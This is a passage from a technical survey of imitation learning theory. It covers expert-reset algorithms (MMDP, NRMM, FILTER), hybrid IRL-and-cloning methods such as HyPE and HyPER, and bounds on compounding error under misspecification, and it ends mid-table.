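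MMDP, or "moment matching by dynamic programming", is PSDP with a reward chooser. To train the policy for step t, it does the following:

1. Load a state that the expert visited at step t.
2. Take a random action there, then follow the policies already trained for the later steps until the episode ends.
3. Record what happened, and repeat many times.
4. Use the recordings to solve a small game for the policy at step t.

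The game in the last item is

min over π in Π, max over f in R, of (1/H) · E( Q_f(s, expert's action) − Q_f(s, π's action) ).

The average is over the expert's states at step t. Q_f is the total of the candidate reward f from step t to the end of the episode when the learner's own policies choose every action after the first. Because the same policies are followed after either the expert's action or the learner's, the game compares only the choice at step t. The training error εₜ is the value of this expression for the policy that MMDP picks, and ε̄ is the average of εₜ over all steps.

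### One policy for the whole task: NRMM

NRMM (no-regret moment matching) trains a single policy by running NRPI with a reward that changes each round. In each round, it records trial episodes that start in expert states, as NRPI does. The reward chooser picks the candidate reward that best separates the expert from the learner, and NRMM scores each recording by its total under that reward. It combines these scores with those from earlier rounds and trains the next policy on all of them to pick high-scoring actions, with a bonus for keeping some randomness. Finally, it returns the policy that did best in validation.

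The reward chooser in NRMM compares whole episodes, so the learner must also run some episodes from the ordinary start. Swamy and colleagues show that using the recordings from reset states instead would be noisier. If the reward varies independently at each step with variance σ², the comparison has variance 2Hσ² with whole episodes and H(H − 1)σ² with the recordings, or 40σ² and 380σ² for H = 20.

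Both algorithms have a second version that runs PSDP or NRPI to completion on each reward before changing the reward. An early draft of the paper concluded that this version would fail, because local search around the expert's states finds policies that match the expert, and the expert may be far from optimal under an invented reward. For example, a reward for speed might favor a sprint over the expert's walk.

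The published paper proves that keeping up with the expert is enough for this approach to work. Suppose the learner's total reward is within some distance of the expert's under each reward function in the sequence, and a no-regret algorithm chooses those functions. Then, over many rounds, the average of the learner's policies comes within the same distance of the expert under every reward function in the class.

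### What each iteration costs

The number of interactions that MMDP needs for one step, or NRMM for one round, is at most proportional to

(H³|A|²/ε²) · log( |Π||R|/δ ),

where ε is the training error allowed and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The proof is a counting argument. Because the recorded actions are random, the algorithm estimates a policy's total by giving a weight of |A| to recordings in which the action matches the policy's choice, and a weight of zero to the rest. One recording can thus contribute up to H|A|. Averaging such numbers to within ε takes on the order of (H|A|)²/ε² recordings, each up to H interactions long. The logarithm ensures that the estimates are accurate for every pair of a policy and a reward at once.

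With H = 20 and |A| = 4, H³|A|² is 128,000. If ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, and there are 4²⁰ policies and 4²⁰ rewards, the formula gives about 750 million interactions per step, ignoring constants. Over 20 steps, MMDP needs about 15 billion interactions, compared with 1.1 trillion for searching the tree. NRMM's total depends on how many rounds it needs. Its average training error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N or log(N)/N after N rounds.

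### Why mistakes still compound

Expert resets shorten the search, but in the worst case the loss still grows with the square of the horizon. For MMDP, the guarantee is

J(expert) − J(π) ≤ ε̄H².

The bound follows from the performance difference lemma, because the game at step t limits the expert's average advantage there to H·εₜ under every candidate reward, including the true one. Summing over the H steps gives ε̄H². NRMM has a bound of the same form, where ε̄ measures how far its policies fall short of the best fixed policy in hindsight. If the reward chooser also learns gradually, its average regret adds to ε̄.

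The earlier robot shows that the bound is tight. It steps off the path at step 1 in a tenth of its 100-step episodes, so it loses 10 on average. Its training error is 0.1 at step 1 and zero at the other 99 steps, so ε̄ is 0.001 and ε̄H² is also 10.

The reset distribution weights every step equally, so only one training episode in 100 begins at step 1, whereas every episode begins there after training. The same robot's error is 0.1 when measured from step 1, so expert resets make the error look 100 times smaller.

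The quadratic bound also changes the comparison of how many interactions each method needs. At H = 20, a training error of 0.1 guarantees only that the loss is at most 40, which is more than the total available reward. On the tree, where the best total is 1, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.5 requires ε̄ = 0.00125. Under the formula, MMDP could then need up to about 100 trillion interactions, more than an exhaustive search would take. At H = 40, the limit is about 5 × 10¹⁶ interactions, while the tree has about 10²⁴ leaves, so the proven advantage appears only at longer horizons. The formula is loose, however, and on the tree a learner with expert resets has very few options to try.

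### Choosing a mistake that does no harm

Behavior cloning also has a quadratic bound, and it needs no interaction. Swamy and colleagues use a three-row example to show what MMDP gains from interaction. At each step, the learner can move up or down one row or stay in place. The expert always stays in the middle row. The goal is to remain in the top two rows, so the middle and top rows are equally good.

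Suppose the learner's policy for step 2 wrongly moves down with probability εH, and its policies for all later steps go straight. What should the learner do at step 1?

Behavior cloning copies the expert and goes straight. With probability εH, the learner then drops to the bottom row at step 2 and stays there for the remaining H − 1 steps, so the expected loss is εH(H − 1). With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the chance of dropping is 0.1 and the expected loss is 9.9.

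MMDP has already trained the later policies when it reaches step 1, so its trial episodes include the flaw. In these episodes, moving up first works better. If the learner then moves down at step 2, it lands in the middle row, and otherwise it stays in the top row, so it loses nothing in either case. The learner therefore chooses a different action from the expert at step 1 to allow for a later mistake that it cannot avoid.

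MMDP moves up if the candidate rewards all favor the top two rows. But the paper's general analysis also allows the opposite of each reward, which here would reward being in the bottom row. Copying the expert's action at step 1 makes the two totals in MMDP's game equal under every reward, whereas moving up looks worse under the opposite reward. The cautious choice would then be to go straight, and MMDP would lose as much as cloning. The version that runs PSDP to completion on each reward avoids this problem because its reward chooser compares whole episodes, and a learner that drops to the bottom row falls behind the expert only under the original reward.

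### Mixing expert resets with ordinary starts

Ordinary IRL has a linear bound but an exponential search, while NRMM has a polynomial search but a quadratic bound. FILTER, short for "fast inverted loop training via expert resets", is an attempt to combine the linear bound with the polynomial search. With probability α, a training episode begins in an expert state, as in NRMM. Otherwise, the current policy acts from the ordinary start, and training uses the states it reaches. Setting α = 1 gives NRMM, and α = 0 gives a form of ordinary IRL.

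One option is to fix α at 0.5. Another is to lower it from 1 to 0 during training, so that the learner quickly finds a rough policy and then corrects the mistakes that compound. *DiscoDemo* (2026), which trains simulated robots from 20 demonstrations, uses a similar schedule. It first resets robots to states near the end of each demonstration, and moves the starting point earlier whenever at least nine of the latest ten attempts from there succeed. Once the robots can complete half of the demonstrations from the beginning, all episodes switch to the task's ordinary starting states. *DiscoDemo* has a known test for success, so it can measure progress without a reward chooser.

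FILTER's guarantee is the smaller of the two existing bounds:

J(expert) − J(π) ≤ min( ε̄H², ε̄_RL·H ).

Here ε̄ is the training error on expert states, and ε̄_RL is the average gap per step under the worst-case reward, over whole episodes from the ordinary start. If H = 100, ε̄ = 0.001 and ε̄_RL = 0.05, the bounds are 10 and 5, so the guarantee is the smaller one, 5. The second bound holds almost by definition, since multiplying the gap per step by the number of steps gives the total gap. The formula does not show that training with a given α will make either error small.

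Swamy and colleagues say it is difficult to prove a stronger guarantee. FILTER trains on a mixture of expert states and the learner's own states, and good performance on the mixture does not guarantee good performance on either part, because gains in one can offset losses in the other. Standard tools for relating two distributions give bounds too weak to be useful when the policy is a neural network. A similar difficulty arose in the analysis of LOLS, which mixes two ways of finishing an episode.

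### Tests on walking robots and mazes

Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on five simulated tasks. In three of them a robot had to walk, hop or run, and in the other two a four-legged robot had to cross a large maze. They left out MMDP because episodes could last 1,000 steps. They compared two variants of FILTER with behavior cloning and with a strong version of ordinary IRL, which was FILTER with α = 0. One variant chose rewards against the latest policy, and the other against the whole history of policies.

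For the three movement tasks, the learners received 25 demonstrations from an expert trained by reinforcement learning. Plain behavior cloning already matches the expert with that many demonstrations. To make the tasks harder, Swamy and colleagues had the simulator sometimes replace the learner's action with a random one. The demonstrations contained no such noise, so the learner had to recover from disturbances the expert had never shown. The mazes had no added noise and used demonstrations from a public dataset.

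Over 10 runs with different random seeds, both variants of FILTER found good policies faster than ordinary IRL in four of the five tasks, and they also outperformed behavior cloning in four. Neither variant was clearly better. The horizontal axis of the plots counts only the interactions used to improve the policy. After every 5,000 such steps, the learner also ran four whole episodes to update the reward, which could take up to 4,000 more steps. Ordinary IRL ran the same extra episodes, so the comparison is fair, but the total number of interactions is higher than the plots show.

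The best α differed between tasks. For the movement tasks, α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1. The suggested reason is that the learner also has to connect its own starting state to the expert's states, for instance by getting up to speed before matching the expert's gait. A more complex schedule for lowering α did no better than the fixed value. In the mazes, α = 1 worked best, probably because exploration is the main difficulty there. Swamy and colleagues recommend a higher α for problems that are harder to explore.

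Other starting states may be better still. In *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, Mehra (2025) used a few demonstrations and a simulator that could start in any state, but for ordinary reinforcement learning rather than imitation learning. Choosing starting states with a measure of safety, based on how long episodes lasted, greatly sped up learning on a task with rare rewards.

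The maze results are weaker evidence for resets than they appear, because the policy began with 10,000 steps of behavior cloning and then kept training on the expert's recorded actions alongside its own experience. Ren and colleagues later attributed FILTER's strongest maze scores to this combination. The code also departed from the theory in all five tasks. In NRMM's analysis, the policy improves only at the state where an episode resumes, but the code improved it at every state that followed. Swamy and colleagues found that this usually helped, although it could worsen the guarantee by a factor of H.

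None of the tasks tested a learner whose policy class was weaker than the expert's. In the movement tasks, the expert and learner used the same network design and training settings. The learner could not reproduce the expert's episodes exactly because of the random actions in the environment, not because of a limit on what it could represent.

### What the guarantees assume

The 2023 analysis assumes that the learner's policy class contains the expert. Swamy and colleagues say in a footnote that analogous bounds would hold without this assumption. For MMDP, the bound ε̄H² still holds, because εₜ already compares the learner's action with the expert's. But the formula for the number of interactions guarantees a small εₜ only if some policy in the class does about as well as the expert at that step. With a misspecified learner, ε̄ can stay well above zero, and the bound multiplies this remaining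 error by H².

NRMM's proof uses the assumption more directly. Its training error compares the learner with the best policy in the class. To compare the learner with the expert, the proof relies on that best policy doing at least as well as the expert in the expert's states. This is certain if the expert is in the class. Otherwise, the bound needs an extra term for how much better the expert does than the best policy in the class.

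Espinosa-Dice and colleagues later called the assumption impractical. They also objected that the analysis treats the expert's state distribution as fully known, as if there were unlimited demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues had already suggested adding states from imperfect demonstrations to the reset distribution when expert data are scarce, while still using only the expert's data to choose rewards, and conjectured that similar guarantees would hold.

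The other assumption is that the simulator can start in any state. MMDP and NRMM rely on this in every training episode, and FILTER relies on it in a fraction α of them. Ren and colleagues object that this is unrealistic for many physical machines, such as household robots. Their alternative still requires only that the learner keep up with the expert, but it doesn't require placing the learner in the expert's states.

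## 2020–2024: Combining inverse reinforcement learning with behavior cloning

Demonstrations record the expert's actions as well as its states, but resets to expert states, as in FILTER, do not use the actions. Behavior cloning learns from the actions without interacting with the environment, so it can provide a rough version of the policy that IRL needs a long search to find. Researchers have combined the two methods in four ways: starting IRL from a cloned policy, adding a cloning term to the IRL objective, running the clone to estimate the expert's behavior more precisely, and mixing the expert's data into the learner's own training data.

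### Starting from a cloned policy

The obvious way to combine the two methods is to clone first and then switch to IRL. Jena, Liu and Sycara (2020) tried this with GAIL in *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning*, using simulated robots that included a four-legged "ant", a running "half-cheetah", a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The scores are total rewards in each task's own units, averaged over three training runs.

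| Training | Ant | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 2,967 | −389 | 1,776 | 789 |
| GAIL from scratch | 2,733 | 4,547 | 3,036 | 6,718 |
| Cloning, then GAIL | 1,238 | 3,808 | 14 | 712 |
| GAIL with a fading cloning term | 3,942 | 4,558 | 3,554 | 6,800 |
| Expert | 4,067 | 4,501 | 3,593 | 6,513 |

In all four tasks, GAIL initialized with a behavior-cloned policy ended with a lower score than GAIL trained from scratch. On the hopper, its final score was 14, about what random actions score, although the cloned policy alone had scored 1,776. In a grid-world task with a locked door, the score fell to zero once training switched to GAIL and never recovered.

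Jena and colleagues offer two explanations, which they did not test separately. Networks initialized from earlier training sometimes generalize worse than networks trained from scratch. They had also trained the clone on only 70% of the demonstrations, keeping the rest for validation. An untrained reward function is a less likely cause, since they had trained it to distinguish the clone from the expert before GAIL began.

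### Adding a cloning term to the objective

The fading term in the table worked better. In each round, the learner minimizes

α · (cloning loss) + (1 − α) · (GAIL loss),

where the cloning loss is low if the policy gives the expert's recorded actions a high probability. The weight α starts near 1 and halves every 10 rounds, so after 50 rounds it is about 0.03. Early in training the reward function carries little information, and the cloning term supplies most of the guidance.

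Jena and colleagues also tried keeping α constant, with a single demonstration. A larger α made the learner improve faster at first but lowered its final score, which they attribute to overfitting to the few recorded actions. Gradually removing the term should also help a misspecified learner, because in the last rounds it chooses among its imperfect policies almost entirely by their consequences.

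A related method penalizes the learner for straying from a policy already trained by behavior cloning. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the learner's policy π and this clone. At a given state, KL(π ‖ clone) is the average, over the actions π takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability to the clone's. It is zero if the two policies agree and large if π often takes an action that the clone almost never takes.

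*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyzes this penalty for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner observes the reward. The learner maximizes

J(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ clone),

with the divergence added up over the steps of an episode. If training comes within ε of the best value of this objective, then

J(expert) − J(π) ≤ ε + λ · KL(expert ‖ clone).

The proof uses the fact that the penalty is never negative, so J(π) is at least the learner's penalized score. That score is within ε of the best penalized score, which is at least the expert's penalized score, J(expert) − λ · KL(expert ‖ clone).

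If the policy class contains a policy very close to the expert, the divergence between expert and clone shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. A larger λ is then safe, and the number of interactions needed also falls in proportion to 1/n. If the clone is misspecified, the divergence stops shrinking at some positive value. Then either the penalty leaves a permanent loss, or λ must stay small and further demonstrations no longer reduce the number of interactions needed. The proof also assumes that the learner could have chosen the expert policy, which is false for a misspecified learner.

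The two-policy example from the beginning shows how the penalty can make the learner repeat the clone's errors. Behavior cloning chose a policy that steps off the path at step 1 and loses all the reward over one that disagrees with the expert at five states and collects 95. Suppose the clone takes its most likely action with probability 0.99 in every state. The better policy departs from that action six times, at step 1 and at the five states where it disagrees with the expert. Each departure adds about 4.6 to the divergence, or about 27.6 in total. If λ exceeds about 3.4, the penalty outweighs the 95 in reward, and the learner steps off the path again.

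Ren and colleagues also warn that the penalty can make the learner average incompatible behaviors. If the drone swerved left around some trees and right around others, a clone of it may center its predictions on flying straight ahead, and the penalty then pulls the learner toward the tree.

A clone can also be overconfident where it has little data. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) examined clones that output an average action and a variance. They found that the variance of a neural-network clone collapsed toward zero away from the demonstrations. The KL penalty includes the squared distance between the learner's and the clone's average actions, divided by twice the clone's variance. A distance of 0.1 therefore adds 0.5 to the penalty if the variance is 0.01, but 50 if it is 0.0001.

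To isolate the effect, Rudner and colleagues trained a simulated hand to open a door, using clones with identical average actions but different variances. The average actions alone opened the door about 80% of the time. Learners trained from these clones succeeded at most 20% of the time when the variances came from neural networks, and nearly always when they came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows away from its data. These experiments also used observed rewards. In IRL, the reward changes from round to round, so it does even less to offset a badly calibrated penalty.

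### Using the clone to estimate what the expert does

IRL compares the learner's average behavior with the expert's, but a few demonstrations give a noisy estimate of the expert's average. Suppose wind blows an expert drone into a stand of trees on 10% of flights, but by chance this happens on 3 of the 10 recorded flights. Training a learner to match the recordings exactly gives it an incentive to steer into the trees on purpose.

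*Replay estimation* reduces this noise by running a clone in a simulator. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, use the following steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and clone the expert on the first half.
2. Run the clone many times from the ordinary start.
3. Give every state a weight between 0 and 1 for how well the clone seems to know the expert's action there. Multiply the weights along each episode, so that a late state counts fully only if the clone was reliable all the way to it.
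4. Estimate the expert's averages from the clone's episodes where this product is high, and from the second half of the demonstrations where it is low.
5. Run IRL against the combined estimate.

The clone's extra flights would show trees about 10% of the time, because the simulator samples new wind for each flight. For problems with few states and an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, the worst-case loss is of order H²/n for cloning and H/√n for IRL on the raw demonstrations. Replay estimation achieves the smaller of H^(3/2)/n and H/√n. With H = 100 and n = 1,000, and ignoring constants and the number of states, the loss is 10 for cloning, about 3.2 for IRL and 1 for replay estimation. No method can improve on replay estimation's rate in the worst case.

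The experiments used simulated robots with episodes of about 1,000 steps and at most 20 demonstrations. To set the weights, Swamy and colleagues trained several clones from different initializations and measured their largest disagreement in each state. With 12 demonstrations and 100 runs of the clone, replay estimation nearly matched the expert on a task where plain IRL made hardly any progress. After publishing the first version of the paper, they tuned the baseline and fixed bugs in their own method, which narrowed the gap on the noisy tasks but did not close it.

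The theory assumes that the learner's policy class contains the expert. One term of the bound is H² times the average difference between the clone's and the expert's action probabilities, weighted by confidence in the clone. Low weights keep this term small where the clone is wrong. But clones with the same limitation can all make the same mistake, and because they agree, they receive a high weight. IRL would then imitate the mistake as if the expert had made it.

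### Keeping up with the expert is enough

The fourth way, mixing expert data into training, rests on a more general result. In ordinary IRL, the policy step searches for the best policy under each invented reward. The 2023 analysis of expert resets required the policy only to keep up with the expert in every round. Ren and colleagues relaxed this further and proved that any policy algorithm works if it keeps up with the expert on average over the rounds.

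In round i of N, the reward chooser picks a reward fᵢ and the policy algorithm supplies a policy πᵢ. The policy algorithm's *expert-relative regret* is at most Reg_π if

Σᵢ ( J(expert, fᵢ) − J(πᵢ, fᵢ) ) ≤ Reg_π.

Rounds in which the learner outscores the expert can offset rounds in which it falls behind. The reward chooser has its own regret, Reg_f. To compute it, take the per-step gap between expert and learner under the best single reward in hindsight, summed over the rounds, and subtract the same sum under the rewards actually chosen. For a no-regret method such as gradient descent, Reg_f / N goes to zero as N grows.

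Let π̄ be the mixture that picks one of the N policies at random at the start of each episode, and let r be the true reward. Then

J(expert, r) − J(π̄, r)
= (1/N) Σᵢ ( J(expert, r) − J(πᵢ, r) )
≤ max over f in R of (1/N) Σᵢ ( J(expert, f) − J(πᵢ, f) )
≤ (1/N) Σᵢ ( J(expert, fᵢ) − J(πᵢ, fᵢ) ) + H · Reg_f / N
≤ Reg_π / N + H · Reg_f / N.

The first inequality holds because the true reward is one of the candidates. The second follows from the definition of Reg_f, and the third from the definition of Reg_π. After many rounds only Reg_π / N remains. If the learner trails the expert by 4 in half the rounds and leads by 2 in the other half, the final loss is at most 1 plus the vanishing term.

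This derivation does not require the learner's class to contain the expert, but that assumption affects whether any algorithm can make Reg_π small. Suppose that for every mixture of policies in the class, some candidate reward gives a gap of at least 5 between the expert and the mixture. A good reward chooser will find such rewards, so Reg_π / N cannot stay much below 5. This gap carries through the reduction without being multiplied by the horizon. Factors of H² reappear only because of the particular algorithms used for the policy step.

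PSDP and NRPI both meet the requirement of competing with the expert, but they need resets. Ren and colleagues found that some *hybrid reinforcement learning* algorithms, which train on a mixture of existing data and the learner's own experience, meet it without resets.

### HyPE: expert data in the training buffer

HyPE (hybrid policy emulation) begins every episode from the task's ordinary start. Each round has these steps:

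1. Run the current policy and adjust the reward to widen the gap between expert and learner.
2. Run the policy again and add its episodes to a training buffer, together with an equal batch from the demonstrations.
3. Score everything in the buffer with the current reward, and fit a *critic*, a function that estimates action values, to the mixture.
4. Change the policy to favor actions that the critic values highly.
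5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times before the next change of reward.

On the narrow path, the buffer contains the expert's data from step 60 even if the learner has never reached it. The critic can learn that step 60 leads to reward and pass that value back along the demonstration to step 1. It learns what other actions lead to from the learner's own failures.

With M repetitions in each round, the guarantee is

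J(expert) − J(π̄) ≤ H² · O(1/√M) + H · Reg_f / N.

If M grows like H², the first term grows only linearly with the horizon. For H = 100, this takes about 10,000 repetitions per round, and reducing the term to a single step's reward would take about 100 million, ignoring constants. The guarantee also assumes that the expert is in the policy class, that the environment's complexity is limited, and that the critic's class is closed under the updates, a condition called Bellman completeness. This means that for any critic in the class, the reward plus that critic's value for the best next action must also be in the class.

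### HyPER: resets inside a learned model

HyPER (hybrid policy emulation with resets) gets the benefit of expert resets without placing a real robot in states the expert visited. It learns a model of the environment, and because the model is a program, the learner can start it in any state.

1. Run the current policy in the real environment from the ordinary start.
2. Adjust the reward to widen the gap between expert and learner.
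3. Train the model to predict the next state from the current state and action, using equal amounts of the learner's and the expert's data.
4. Load a random expert state into the model, improve the policy from there as NRPI would, and repeat.

The search takes place entirely inside the model, and real interaction serves only to test the policy and correct the model. Training the model on both kinds of data matters because expert data alone would leave it ignorant of the states that a clumsy learner reaches. The guarantee is

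J(expert) − J(π̄) ≤ ( ε̄_π + 2√ε̄_M ) · H² + H · Reg_f / N,

where ε̄_π is the error of the policy search and ε̄_M that of the model, both averaged over rounds. The model must be extremely accurate for this to promise much. At H = 100, keeping the model's contribution to one step's reward requires ε̄_M to be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹.

| Method | Starting states in the real environment | Other main requirements | Policy term in the bound |
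|---|---|---|---|
| FILTER | Expert states and ordinary starts | None for the expert's actions, which may be missing | min( ε̄H², ε̄_RL·H ) |
| HyPE | Ordinary starts | Recorded expert actions and a suitable critic class | H² · O(1/√M) |
| HyPER | Ordinary starts | Recorded expert actions and an accurate learned model | ( ε̄_π + 2√ε̄_M )H² |

Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER where a simulator allows resets, since it has the strongest guarantees on how much interaction it needs. They suggest HyPER where a good model can be obtained, particularly if one model can be used for many tasks, as for a home robot doing several jobs in one kitchen. HyPE applies most widely, but how much interaction it saves depends on the hybrid algorithm it uses.

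### Tests on robots and large mazes

Ren and colleagues first tested the methods on simulated ant, hopper, walker and humanoid robots. Each learner received 64 demonstrations, and the simulator added random actions, as in the FILTER tests. The comparison included cloning, FILTER, a strong version of ordinary IRL, and that same version with a fixed-weight cloning term. They tried six weights for that term and kept the best for each robot.

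HyPE and HyPER reached the highest rewards, and their lead grew with the difficulty of the task. The model-free methods, including HyPE, ran for 1 million interactions, while HyPER stopped after 150,000. Since the worst-case bounds of HyPE and HyPER are no better than FILTER's, Ren and colleagues suspect that the advantage comes from the expert's actions, which FILTER does not use. The runs with a fixed cloning term also used those actions but learned more slowly, so it seems to matter where the actions enter training. In a critic, they are weighted by the reward they lead to, whereas a cloning term weights them all equally.

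With only 5 demonstrations, HyPE remained the fastest of the model-free IRL methods, but HyPER did poorly, probably because it could not learn an accurate model from so little data.

The other tests used two tasks in which a four-legged robot crosses a large maze, and a public dataset of about a million recorded steps. Every interactive baseline, including FILTER, scored zero. FILTER's strongest earlier maze results had relied on expert data in training as well as resets, and without that data, resets were not enough.

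HyPE made some progress in the mazes but did worse than behavior cloning. It beat cloning when it could reset to expert states in the real environment. HyPER also beat cloning, without any real resets, and matched cloning's performance after about a tenth of the interactions that HyPE with resets needed. Inside its model, HyPER first trained from states in the last 5% of each demonstration, then gradually moved the starting window back to the beginning, much as PSDP works backwards.

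These maze runs do not isolate the effect of the shared buffer. HyPE and the IRL baselines all began with 10,000 steps of behavior cloning, and their policy update also included a cloning term, which copies whatever actions are in the buffer. Adding expert data to the buffer therefore improved the critic and gave the cloning term better actions to copy. Ren and colleagues had also trained HyPER's model on the dataset beforehand. They used 80,000 steps because samples of 10,000 or 25,000 left parts of the maze almost uncovered.

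### Expert bootstrapping and pessimism

In the same year, two other papers studied further uses of the expert data in a learner's buffer. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, changed how the critic learns from this data. A critic normally estimates an action's value as the immediate reward plus the value of the current policy's next action. Early in training that next action is poor, so the critic gives even the expert's actions low values. *Expert bootstrapping* combines the value of the policy's next action with that of the expert's recorded next action, using a soft maximum that stays close to the larger of the two.

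On the hopper, ordinary IRL took 126 rounds to reach 70% of the expert's score. Adding expert data to the buffer cut this to 83, and also adding the expert's next action cut it to 7. The gains were smaller on the other three robots, where learning with both changes was 2.1 to 3.4 times faster than with ordinary IRL.

Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the learner close to the data with a pessimistic critic, which assigns low values to actions that the buffer does not cover. In the tree where the expert always goes left, a learner with an ordinary critic may still have to try the other branches to learn that they are worthless, whereas a pessimistic critic gives them low values from the start. The learner's own episodes keep entering the buffer, so it can still learn to recover from its mistakes.

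In a small maze, pessimistic IRL reached 97% of the expert's performance, compared with 74% for behavior cloning and 21% for IRL that had expert data in its buffer but used an ordinary critic. The results on robots depended on which pessimistic algorithm Wu and colleagues used. On the half-cheetah, IRL with an ordinary critic took 92 rounds to reach and hold 90% of the expert's score. Two of the four pessimistic algorithms took 12 and 48 rounds, but the other two took 150 and 180.

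### When the learner cannot repeat the expert's actions

Ren and colleagues leave open whether hybrid training resists compounding errors when the policy class does not contain the expert. They conjecture that it does, because DAgger and an older form of IRL are known to be robust in this setting. Their experiments don't settle the question, because they disturbed the learner's actions but did not restrict its policy class.

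The guarantees give the conjecture limited support. HyPER's policy search, like NRPI, competes only with policies in the class. If the expert's actions are better than anything the class can produce in the expert's states, the difference enters ε̄_π, and the bound multiplies it by H². Both methods have a further problem when the expert and learner have different bodies. A robot with weak ankles may send the same motor command as its teacher and fall, so the expert's data and the robot's data describe two different environments. A critic or model trained on the mixture has to fit both. FILTER avoids this conflict because it uses only the expert's states.

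Wu and Choudhury are more optimistic, arguing that a learner with expert data in its buffer can pick out the parts of a demonstration it can carry out, whereas cloning tries to copy the whole demonstration. They tested this on a small tree where the learner had "shaky hands", acting at random 20% of the time but able to climb back up after a wrong turn. The learner with expert data in its buffer returned to the expert's path, but the cloned policy did not. This again tests recovery from disturbances, since the learner could represent the expert's choices.

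The ledge example suggests that their second change, expert bootstrapping, could backfire. It would include the expert's recorded jump across the gap in the ledge's estimated value, so the learner would stay on the ledge and fail there, as it does under AggreVaTe. An ordinary critic that has already learned the road's value would avoid this error because its estimates depend on what the learner itself can do next.

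Pessimism can keep the learner from finding the better route in another way. The expert never walks on the gravel road, so the demonstrations contain no data about it, and a pessimistic critic assigns it a low value until the learner happens to go there. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether pessimism is the right approach if the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, since the learner may then have to take a different path to the same goal.

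## 2023–2026: Limits on imitation outside the model class

Expert resets, hybrid training and DAgger all reduce compounding error, but they require either interaction or the expert's time. A 2024 analysis showed that behavior cloning may not need these remedies if the policy class contains the expert. Misspecification then became a leading explanation for the compounding error that people still see in practice, and theorists began to ask how much of that error any algorithm could remove.

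### Judging a clone by whole episodes

The classical bound for behavior cloning multiplies a per-step disagreement rate by H². In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead counted departures per episode. They studied cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, or log loss, which picks the policy that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest total log-probability. Over an episode, these log-probabilities sum to the log-probability of taking all the expert's actions, so the loss evaluates the policy on whole episodes.

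The argument is simplest when the expert and every policy in the class are deterministic. Suppose a policy would depart from the expert at least once in a fraction p of episodes. The chance that n demonstrations reveal no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Adding up this chance over all the policies in Π shows that, with probability 1 − δ, every policy that agrees with all n demonstrations has p ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/n. A learner loses nothing in episodes where it never departs from the expert, and at most H in the others, so

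J(expert) − J(π) ≤ H · log(|Π|/δ)/n.

With a million policies, 1,000 demonstrations, H = 100 and δ = 0.05, the learner departs from the expert in at most 1.7% of episodes and loses at most 1.7 in reward. The classical bound on this loss is 168, more than the total reward. The new argument requires the policy class to contain the expert, since otherwise there may be no policy in it that agrees with every demonstration.

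Foster and colleagues extend the result to stochastic policies. If the expert is stochastic, the worst case is again quadratic in H, although a condition similar to recoverability makes it linear. The linear bound also assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H, which makes the bound quadratic again. They also prove that, without further assumptions about the policy class, querying the expert during training cannot improve on log-loss cloning.

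Their experiments varied episode length in a simulated walking task and in the Atari game *BeamRider*, scaling the total reward to the same range each time. The clone's loss did not depend on episode length in the walking task, and it fell slightly with longer episodes in *BeamRider*.

Besides misspecification, another explanation for compounding errors remains. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that the theory suits discrete actions, which are a poor match for robot control. A motor command is a real number, and a learner almost never reproduces one exactly, so counting episodes without any departure from the expert is of little use. The paper cites a proof that, in the worst case, no change to the learning procedure can prevent errors in continuous control from growing exponentially with the horizon.

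Noise in the expert's recorded actions can also cause exponential growth in the horizon H. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, no offline method can avoid this growth if it must recover the clean expert from noisy demonstrations. The paper's upper bound has a factor that grows like 1/(1 − η)ᴴ, where η is the noise level. This factor is about 170 for η = 5% and H = 100.

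### Longer episodes with a limited learner

Foster and colleagues left a thorough study of misspecification to later work. Song and colleagues ran a similar horizon test on their simulated walker, dog and humanoid tasks, where limited observations keep the learners from fully matching their experts. They tried horizons from 50 to 450 steps on each task, with five runs per horizon, and again scaled the total reward to the same range. On this scale, a flat line means the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon. They also divided the loss by the average error in predicting the expert's actions.

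The cloned policies' loss rose strongly with the horizon, while DAgger's rose less, probably because the expert's labels taught the robots to recover from some mistakes. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental source of compounding errors than a shortage of demonstrations. But the two groups used different tasks and training setups, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of misspecification.

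In a separate comparison, cloning was competitive on the simulated walker but not on the harder dog and humanoid. DAgger performed best on all three and took less computing time than reinforcement learning from the same observations.

### Multiplying the smallest possible error

A misspecified learner cannot remove all of its error, but it can try to do nearly as well as the best policy in its class. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how close it can get using only demonstrations. They measure a policy's *trajectory error* by the squared Hellinger distance between its episodes and the expert's:

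D²(π) = Σ ( √P_expert(episode) − √P_π(episode) )²,

where the sum covers all possible episodes and P is the probability of each. The distance is 0 if the two policies produce the same episodes equally often, and 2 if they have no episodes in common. For a deterministic expert, it lies between p and 2p, where p is again the chance that the learner departs from the expert at least once.

An algorithm has *approximation factor* C if, apart from an error that vanishes with more data,

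D²(learner) ≤ C · min over π in Π of D²(π).

The table gives this factor for several methods, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Factor C | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Log-loss cloning | At least H, and unbounded in the worst case | Demonstrations |
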